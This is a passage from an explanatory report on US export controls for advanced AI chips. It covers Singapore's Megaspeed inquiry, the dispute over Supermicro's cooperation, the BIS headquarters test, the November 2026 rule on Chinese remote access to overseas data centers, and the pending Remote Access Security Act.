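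Even a complete trail might not prove an offense. A company could truthfully declare Malaysia as the destination, install the servers there and sell them to a smuggler a year later. The sale would not make the original declaration false. The roughly 50,000 chips that Nvidia had not found at Megaspeed's sites are therefore weak evidence of an offense in Singapore, even if some of them reached China.

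Singapore had asked the United States and Malaysia for information by March 2025. Malaysia is particularly important because its officials can demand records from data centers and importers there. But *No Malaysian probe yet into Nvidia customer Megaspeed's unit* (Chuah, 2026) reports that Malaysian authorities had not opened an investigation into Speedmatrix by November 10, 2026. Malaysia's trade ministry has since been looking into whether anyone re-exported the company's chips. So for most of Singapore's inquiry, nobody with legal power over the Malaysian records seems to have been investigating Speedmatrix.

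### The dispute over Supermicro and US help

Singapore's public complaint is mainly about Supermicro, the American server maker. The Ministry of Home Affairs says the company "provided limited cooperation" when police asked for information. Police and prosecutors raised this with US authorities at a meeting on July 7, 2025, and asked for help. From September 2025, the police repeated the request several times to the Justice Department and the FBI. In November 2026, the ministry said Singapore had still received little information or assistance regarding Supermicro.

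Supermicro disputes this. A spokesperson said the company had voluntarily provided information and was "engaging with all requests from Singapore authorities to date" (Gerut, 2026, *Super Micro, run by Jensen Huang’s friend*). In the same statement, the spokesperson said it had "fully cooperated" with American and Taiwanese officials. Engaging with requests is a weaker claim than cooperating fully, so the two sides may disagree more about whether Supermicro did enough than about what happened.

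The spokesperson also said that Megaspeed had never been a Supermicro customer. Megaspeed could still have bought Supermicro servers from another company. The statement could also mean that Singapore wanted the records mainly to investigate the other companies in its wider inquiry.

Whether Supermicro dealt with Megaspeed affects how far the missing records explain the outcome of Huang's case. *Alice Huang barred from re-entering Singapore after providing inaccurate information to police* (Koh, 2026) reports that the authorities cited limited information from the US and other jurisdictions as the reason for the insufficient evidence. The ministry's published statement describes the lack of help and then the finding, but does not explicitly state that one caused the other. If Supermicro had no dealings with Megaspeed, either directly or through a reseller, its records would have helped little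 against Huang, and the Malaysian records or those of Aivres would have mattered more.

US agencies have not publicly answered the complaint. *Singapore, US commit to continue discussions on Megaspeed case* (Garekar, 2026) reports that the State Department said it had nothing to add and the FBI did not respond. The Justice Department referred Garekar to its March 2026 announcement that Supermicro co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw and two others had been arrested over an alleged scheme to send about $2.5 billion in servers to China through a company in Southeast Asia. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Supermicro says it was a victim of the scheme.

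That reference may partly explain why Washington wasn't cooperating. US prosecutors were probably already building the case when Singapore asked for help in 2025. They may not have wanted to hand over evidence that could reach the suspects or complicate a trial, which is now due in March 2027. Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development and information, seemed to allow for this possibility. When asked about the lack of cooperation, she declined to speculate and said law enforcement agencies often have reasons for providing or withholding information, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore engaging US, businesses after new AI chip controls* (2026).

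Teo had discussed the case with Christopher Landau, the US deputy secretary of state, during a visit to Washington on November 12 and 13. Her ministry said both countries would keep communicating about Megaspeed, but did not disclose the facts discussed or any next steps.

### Two accounts of the June 2025 check

The US Commerce and Justice departments released their account four days after Singapore published its own. The two accounts agree that BIS checked Megaspeed in June 2025 but describe the visit differently.

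| | U.S. Department of Justice and Commerce | Ministry of Home Affairs |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the country's own inquiry | 2024 | February 2025 |
| Who carried out the check | BIS agents "in conjunction with Singaporean law enforcement officials" | BIS, with Huang present |
| Kind of check | An end-use check, later called an "enforcement action" | A voluntary post-shipment verification |
| Interview with Huang | Part of the same account as the check | Singapore police interviewed her that day for their own inquiry |
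| When Singapore learned of US interest | Not mentioned | Through the check |

These accounts are mostly compatible. BIS may have told Singapore about the visit shortly beforehand, and the police may then have taken a rare chance to interview her, since she didn't live in Singapore. BIS and the police could both have questioned her. The police are unlikely to have chosen the same day without knowing about the visit.

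Singapore described the visit as voluntary. US agents have no power to force their way into an office in Singapore, so Megaspeed could presumably have refused, though it might then have lost access to American goods. The American phrase "enforcement action" makes the visit sound more compulsory.

The United States had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024, and in early 2025 Singapore asked US officials for information about server exports. Neither government has said whether that request mentioned Megaspeed. If it did, US officials kept quiet about their own inquiry for several months; if not, they may not have known that Singapore was interested in the same company. Investigators often keep open cases secret, but here the secrecy meant that the two governments examined the company separately when each had records the other could have used.

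### After the blacklisting

On November 24, 2026, hours after the US put Megaspeed on the Entity List, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said in Canberra that Singapore's own investigation would continue. He repeated that Singapore does not enforce America's export controls but does not want companies to use the country as a "conduit" for getting around them (Wong Pei Ting, 2026, *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*).

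The prime minister also disclosed that Singapore was working with Washington on sharing information and on "a mechanism where America can do its own enforcement". He did not describe the mechanism in detail. It could mean regular end-use checks, US access to Singapore's trade records, or both.

Such a mechanism would be consistent with the government's position on Manus, that foreign enforcement in Singapore requires Singapore's consent, which it seems willing to give here. But giving US officials access to Singapore's records would solve only part of the problem because, as the prime minister acknowledged, Singapore does not have full information on where the chips end up. The two governments were still trying to establish who used the chips Megaspeed had bought and to verify the purchase documents.

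He also defended the decision to release Huang, saying that the authorities had been thorough and had no basis for further prosecution. He was milder than the Home Affairs Ministry about American help, saying only that not all of the information Singapore had asked for was "forthcoming". Singapore was also looking into other companies that might be using its position as a trading hub to reroute AI chips.

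Malaysia responded more directly than Singapore to the US blacklist. Its government advised data center operators not to host the seven listed companies, lease them space or provide them with services, according to CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026). That advice could do more than the US listing itself to stop Megaspeed from using its existing chips. The steps Singapore's prime minister described concern information and investigation, and none would end Megaspeed's registration or close its office.

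Singapore has a strong reason to cooperate, because the US chip rule of November 2026 also requires licenses for shipments to Singapore. Teo said her government was talking to affected businesses and US officials about how legitimate companies could keep access to AI hardware. By November 18 the two countries had agreed to follow up on arrangements for "trusted access" to American technology, according to CNA's *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements* (2026). The US might well expect better information about buyers in return.

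It is less clear whether Singapore will tighten its own rules on company ownership or chip shipments. In 2025 Shanmugam thought existing laws were adequate for domestic cases but hard to enforce across several countries. He did not rule out changing them if investigators found out more.

### Does Singapore treat Chinese-founded companies differently?

Officially, Singapore does not treat companies differently based on where they come from. Shanmugam said that Singapore welcomes reputable companies from the United States, China, Europe and elsewhere, and that it will not tolerate companies using Singapore to get around any trading partner's export controls. The fraud law applies to false statements, so it needs no equivalent of the US headquarters test. Who controls Megaspeed matters to Singapore police mainly if someone lied about it or if it helps show who knew about a false declaration.

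The Megaspeed inquiry broadly fits this policy. Singapore opened it over suspected false declarations, without a foreign request, and said it warned Huang because she had made inaccurate statements. But the case can't show whether police would have treated an American or Japanese chief executive the same way, and there is no obvious comparison, since few companies in the region have bought so many restricted chips.

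Singapore let Huang leave after a warning, seemingly because evidence was hard to get. Some critics might instead suspect that Singapore goes easy on companies it wants to attract, since it offers tax deductions and grants that Chinese AI companies can use. But police who wanted to protect an investor would be unlikely to have held its chief executive's passport for eight months.

In practice, though, the law is likely to affect companies with Chinese customers or owners more than others. A company supplying a bank in Tokyo has no reason to lie about where its servers are going, while one secretly supplying a buyer in Shanghai does. The planned mechanism with Washington could widen that difference, because US officials would presumably use information from Singapore to apply the headquarters test, which Singapore does not use.

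## US rules that look past the place of registration

The headquarters test treats a buyer as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China. The test took effect on November 17, 2023, 13 months after the first US chip controls. Until then, a Chinese company that could not import an advanced chip could usually buy it through a subsidiary in Singapore.

The test formally covers Macau and the countries in "Country Group D:5", which are under a US arms embargo. The group includes China, Russia and Iran, but the dispute over AI chips is mostly about China.

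The 2023 rule also required licenses for shipments to a wider group of countries, such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Sellers could expect approval for local buyers in those countries but refusal for subsidiaries of Chinese companies, according to Fenwick's *BIS Publishes New FAQs Related to Updated Advanced Computing/Supercomputing Rules*. Singapore and Malaysia were not in that group, so the headquarters test was usually the only reason a seller would need a license to supply an ordinary data center in either country.

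### How the test fell into doubt

Between May 2025 and May 2026, some exporters were unsure whether the test still applied to the most powerful chips. The problem came from where the test sat in the regulations. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) gives the history:

1. In 2023 BIS wrote the test into § 744.23 of the EAR as a separate control on buyers.
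2. In January 2025 the Biden administration's diffusion rule created a worldwide license requirement for the most powerful class of AI chips. BIS moved the headquarters test for those chips into § 742.6, alongside the new requirement.
3. In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the diffusion rule, but it left § 742.6 in the regulations.

By June 2025, the test that applied to H100 exports had therefore moved to a section that BIS had largely stopped enforcing. The requirement for a weaker class of chips apparently stayed in § 744.23, so the doubt about enforcement affected only the most advanced chips.

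BIS says the test is older than the diffusion rule and survived when BIS dropped that rule's new requirements. In January 2026, after dropping those requirements, BIS kept a presumption of denial for H200-level chips going to Chinese-headquartered buyers outside China. This supports its position, because the presumption would have made little sense if those sales needed no license.

In the May 2025 announcement, BIS told its officials not to enforce the diffusion rule or its license requirements, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The law firm's summary mentions no exception for Chinese subsidiaries. An exporter could have concluded in good faith that a sale to a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary no longer needed a license, though a careful one would have asked BIS first. Crowell & Moring's *BIS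 Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) treats the ambiguity as real, but Trump administration officials disputed that there had ever been a gap, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026).

Nobody seems to know how many chips Chinese subsidiaries bought that year. Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole* cites a single unnamed source, who told the South China Morning Post that the number was probably in the hundreds of thousands. Megaspeed's recorded imports were about 136,000 chips in almost three years, so the estimate would require several buyers of that size or a few much larger ones. That is possible, given how much computing Chinese internet companies want, but one source is weak evidence for it.

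### The guidance of May 31, 2026

BIS confirmed in a one-page document that sellers need a license to supply the most powerful chips anywhere outside the United States when the chips are "for entities headquartered in, or whose ultimate parent company is headquartered in" China or the other listed places. On June 17, BIS added in its *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) that the requirement covers servers and other products containing the chips.

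Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary Apex is covered, and would still be covered however many companies Alibaba put between them. The word "for" may matter too. If a Singaporean trader orders servers that a Chinese company will take over on delivery, the servers are arguably for the Chinese company.

"Until further notice", the guidance does not require "bona fide" data center operators who otherwise comply with the EAR to stop using, storing or servicing chips that Chinese subsidiaries had already installed. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's New Enforcement Guidance Clarifies License Requirement for Exports* (2026) takes this to include operators who may have received chips without a valid license.

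BIS can withdraw this reprieve for operators, and the guidance gives no similar protection to the companies that sold the chips. BIS regards the license requirement as having applied all along, so it considers an unlicensed sale in late 2025 illegal. The guidance refers exporters to the procedure for reporting their own violations.

### Can a company move out of reach?

BIS did not define "headquartered" in the guidance. Treasury's rules on American investment abroad are more explicit, because they also include a test of where managers direct the company. BIS would probably consider similar facts, but exporters have no official list of them to check.

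As worded, the test still doesn't cover a company that has really moved and has no Chinese parent. Manus had a good case for being outside it at the end of 2025, because its offices in China were empty. Topview and Megaspeed would have a weaker case, because Topview has an office in Hangzhou and Megaspeed had directors who reportedly lived in China.

Large minority shareholders are harder to classify. Tencent became Manus's largest shareholder in 2026, but the largest shareholder is not necessarily a parent. A cautious seller might treat such a shareholder as a parent if it can appoint most of the directors or veto the budget.

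The Bureau of Industry and Security's November 2026 rule requires chip exporters and data centers to investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect ownership or control by people in China. Chinese ownership is not itself the legal test, but a seller who finds it will want proof that the headquarters has moved, and a shared office address is unlikely to be enough.

### The rule of November 19, 2026

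The guidance did not cover renting, so a Chinese company that could not buy chips through its Singapore subsidiary could still rent them that way. The January rule on H200s (BIS, 2026) had only required applicants to list remote users with Chinese parent companies. The November rule applies the headquarters test to rented computing much more widely.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in its announcement that Treasury and the National Security Council, the president's main forum for security policy, had directed the work on the rule and written it. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." Treasury's role fits Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's complaint that the Commerce Department had been slow to act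 against Megaspeed.

**Data centers that serve Chinese companies.** A seller now needs a license if it knows its chips will go to a data center anywhere outside the United States that will supply a "significant" amount of computing to companies that are headquartered in China or have an ultimate parent there. In the EAR, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable, so a seller can't avoid the requirement simply by not asking.

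Significant means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure BIS also uses for single chips. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second:

- 990 × 16 = about 15,800 per H100
- 12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = about 760 H100s

The limit for the newer B200, which scores about 36,000, is about 333 chips. Renting 760 H100s at the illustrative price of $2.50 per chip per hour costs around $1.4 million a month, and a small startup will rarely need that many. Each of the monthly agreements Megaspeed signed with Apex in late 2024 would have paid for about ten times as many H100s.

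According to Morrison Foerster, BIS counts "linked data centers" together toward the limit. These are sites networked to share resources and balance their workloads, so an operator cannot stay under the limit by spreading a customer's work across them. The firm's summary also suggests that Chinese customers count together, so a neocloud with twenty small Chinese customers should add up their use.

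The seller or re-exporter applies to BIS for a license before delivery. If a data center receives its chips for some other purpose and later begins serving Chinese companies above the limit, its owner or operator has to apply, because a change in how someone uses controlled goods can count as an in-country transfer under the EAR even if the goods don't move. BIS reviews applications case by case.

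Data centers that were already supplying Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license. Those that continue without one may "face future export restrictions". BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, such as software that chooses videos on a social media app or products in an online shop, because it does not think they pose the same threat to national security.

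The separate license requirement for Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil applies to all customers except American-headquartered companies and their subsidiaries, which are exempt only if the exporter reports the shipment. If Meta had been able to keep Manus, Manus could have received chips in Singapore under this exemption.

The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. BIS also warned that it would watch for governments that "tolerate evasion" and might respond with import restrictions, tighter chip controls or a lower status in the US export system. This warning gives Singapore another reason to help US investigators.

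The rule still does not make cloud computing an export in itself, which limits its effect on older contracts. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, concludes that BIS has narrowed its old position on the cloud but not abandoned it. However, Morrison Foerster notes that BIS makes "significant but contestable" assertions about the legality of earlier data centers that Chinese companies used remotely. Operators therefore can't be sure that BIS will accept all their past business as lawful.

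### One order at three dates

Suppose three companies each order 1,000 H100s for a data center in Singapore. None is on the Entity List.

- **The startup** belongs to the two engineers and the Chinese venture fund from the earlier example. The founders have really moved and run it from Singapore. It will use the chips itself.
- **The subsidiary** is a Singapore company wholly owned by a large internet company in Hangzhou.
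- **The neocloud** has a Singaporean owner and Singapore-based managers. It will rent all the chips to Chinese companies, but it chose the quantity itself and is not buying on any customer's behalf.

| Buyer | Mid-2025 | June 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Startup | No license needed | No license needed | License needed, because the chips are going to Singapore |
| Subsidiary | License needed according to BIS, though exporters had doubts | License needed, refusal likely | License needed, refusal likely |
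| Neocloud | No license needed | No license needed | License needed, because of both Singapore and the customers |

The headquarters test never covered the startup because it had actually moved to Singapore, but being in Singapore became a problem in November 2026. The startup would have had an easier time in Tokyo, since Japan is not one of the five countries. If the founders had stayed in Beijing and moved only the registration, the startup would have been in the same position as the subsidiary from the beginning.

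The results differ if the first two companies rent the chips instead. Both could generally do so in mid-2025 and June 2026. In December 2026, a data center needs a license to supply the subsidiary with all 1,000 chips, which total about 15.8 million units. It can supply the startup without counting those chips toward the limit, provided it is satisfied that the startup is headquartered in Singapore.

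Moving therefore became less useful for buying chips in Singapore but more useful for renting them. A startup that wants to rent more than 760 H100s today has a reason to move its management out of China.

The neocloud has the most to lose. If it had the chips and the Chinese customers before November 19, it needs a license by February to keep serving them above the 750-chip limit. Alternatively, it could cut their use to the limit and find other customers for the remaining chips.

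Nscale, a British neocloud, signed a deal that gave Spring (SG), a Singapore subsidiary of ByteDance, access to more than 2,000 B200s in Norway, according to *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* (Morales, 2026). Spring accounted for 73% of Nscale's revenue in 2025. Two thousand B200s come to about 72 million units, six times the limit. The control on data centers applies in Norway even though it is not one of the five countries. Nscale therefore seems to need a license to continue, unless the exemption for recommender systems covers ByteDance's use of the chips.

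### Objections from industry

Cloud companies complain most readily about the practical work of complying. An operator has to find out where a customer's ultimate parent is headquartered, work out which of its own sites are linked, and keep checking for changes in the customer's ownership. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the method of adding up sites to be major subjects of the public comments due by January 19, 2027. The firm suggests that operators consider keeping the computing they supply to Chinese customers separate from the rest.

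A commenter on the first chip controls from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) argued that companies' own compliance programs should reduce the need for more regulation. BIS replied in 2023 that such programs follow the rules as written and cannot replace them. Nvidia's compliance team had cleared Megaspeed, which supports BIS's position.

Another objection is that customers will go elsewhere. Commenters on the first controls warned that if the US acted alone, it would alienate allies and help Chinese suppliers. BIS conceded that Chinese suppliers might try to fill the gap but judged the security risk to be worse. That trade-off is harder to defend for chips that Chinese companies can buy from Huawei than for the best Nvidia chips, which have no close Chinese substitute in large quantities. Beijing's reluctance to allow H200 imports also suggests that it would promote domestic chips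 whatever Washington did.

Companies in the five countries have a more specific complaint, which is that a Singaporean neocloud with no Chinese customers now needs a license while an American competitor in the same building does not. BIS justifies the requirement by citing a higher risk of diversion in those countries. But US prosecutors have charged a co-founder of Supermicro and obtained a guilty plea from a businessman in Houston, so an American headquarters does not guarantee against diversion either. EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026) reports that Singapore is reviewing the rule.

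### Objections from advocates of stricter controls

Others think the rule leaves too many loopholes. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls remote access a "path of least resistance" for companies that cannot get chips shipped to them. It also criticizes the decision to sell H200s to China because those chips add to the computing power available there for building better models. Restricting a Chinese company's use of rented H100s in Malaysia is hard to reconcile with offering it more powerful H200s in Shenzhen.

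The threshold is another weakness. A Chinese company that rented 750 H100s for a year could perform about 9 × 10^24 operations at 40% of their theoretical speed, a common assumption for training. That is just under the 10^25 at which Treasury bans American investment in a Chinese AI developer. The company could also rent 750 more from an unconnected data center.

The rule on linked sites addresses part of this. Training one large model requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, so a company combining several rented sites would probably link them and exceed the limit. The leading models also take far more than 10^25 operations to train. But running a finished model for customers is much easier to divide, because different sites can serve different users. A Chinese company could do a good deal of that with separate small contracts.

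The exemption for recommender systems may be harder to enforce. The same chips can recommend videos at one time and train a language model at another, and a data center operator often can't see which they are doing. Without the exemption, though, ByteDance might need licensed data centers just to run TikTok outside China. BIS could ask for audits or technical records, but those would add to the costs that cloud companies already object to.

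### The bills in Congress

The main bill on this subject is the Remote Access Security Act. It would amend the law behind the EAR to let BIS control remote access to American technology where using it "could pose a serious risk" to US national security or foreign policy, according to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. BIS could then control that access even when no chips are shipped or transferred.

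The House passed an earlier version of the Remote Access Security Act in 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. Representative Michael Lawler, a Republican, introduced the current version, H.R. 2683, in April 2025, and the House passed it on January 12, 2026, as Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) reports. The Senate referred it to its Banking Committee, according to Congress.wiki's *Remote Access Security Act*, and does not seem to have passed it since. Republicans David McCormick and Tom Cotton and Democrats Ron Wyden and Chris Coons support a Senate version, S. 3519.

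The November rule has made the bill less urgent but not redundant. The rule covers data centers abroad, because BIS can control a chip's export only if the chip leaves the United States. A Chinese company that rents chips in Texas therefore seems to fall outside it. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, the bill is meant to control, among other things, access to computing hosted in the United States.

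The bill would also put BIS on firmer legal ground by giving it explicit power over remote access. A neocloud could argue that it made no new transfer by continuing to serve a customer it had before November 19, which may be why BIS threatened such companies with future export restrictions rather than immediate penalties. Under the bill, BIS could regulate the service itself.

Supporters disagree about the details. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), recommends broadening the Senate version's definition of cloud infrastructure. Industry groups and foreign governments, by contrast, are wary of giving Washington sweeping authority over a service that crosses borders, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026).

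Even if the bill passes, BIS would have to decide which users to restrict. It would probably use the headquarters test again. A clear definition of "headquartered" would then matter even more, because cloud companies would have to apply it to customers who may sign up online in a few minutes.
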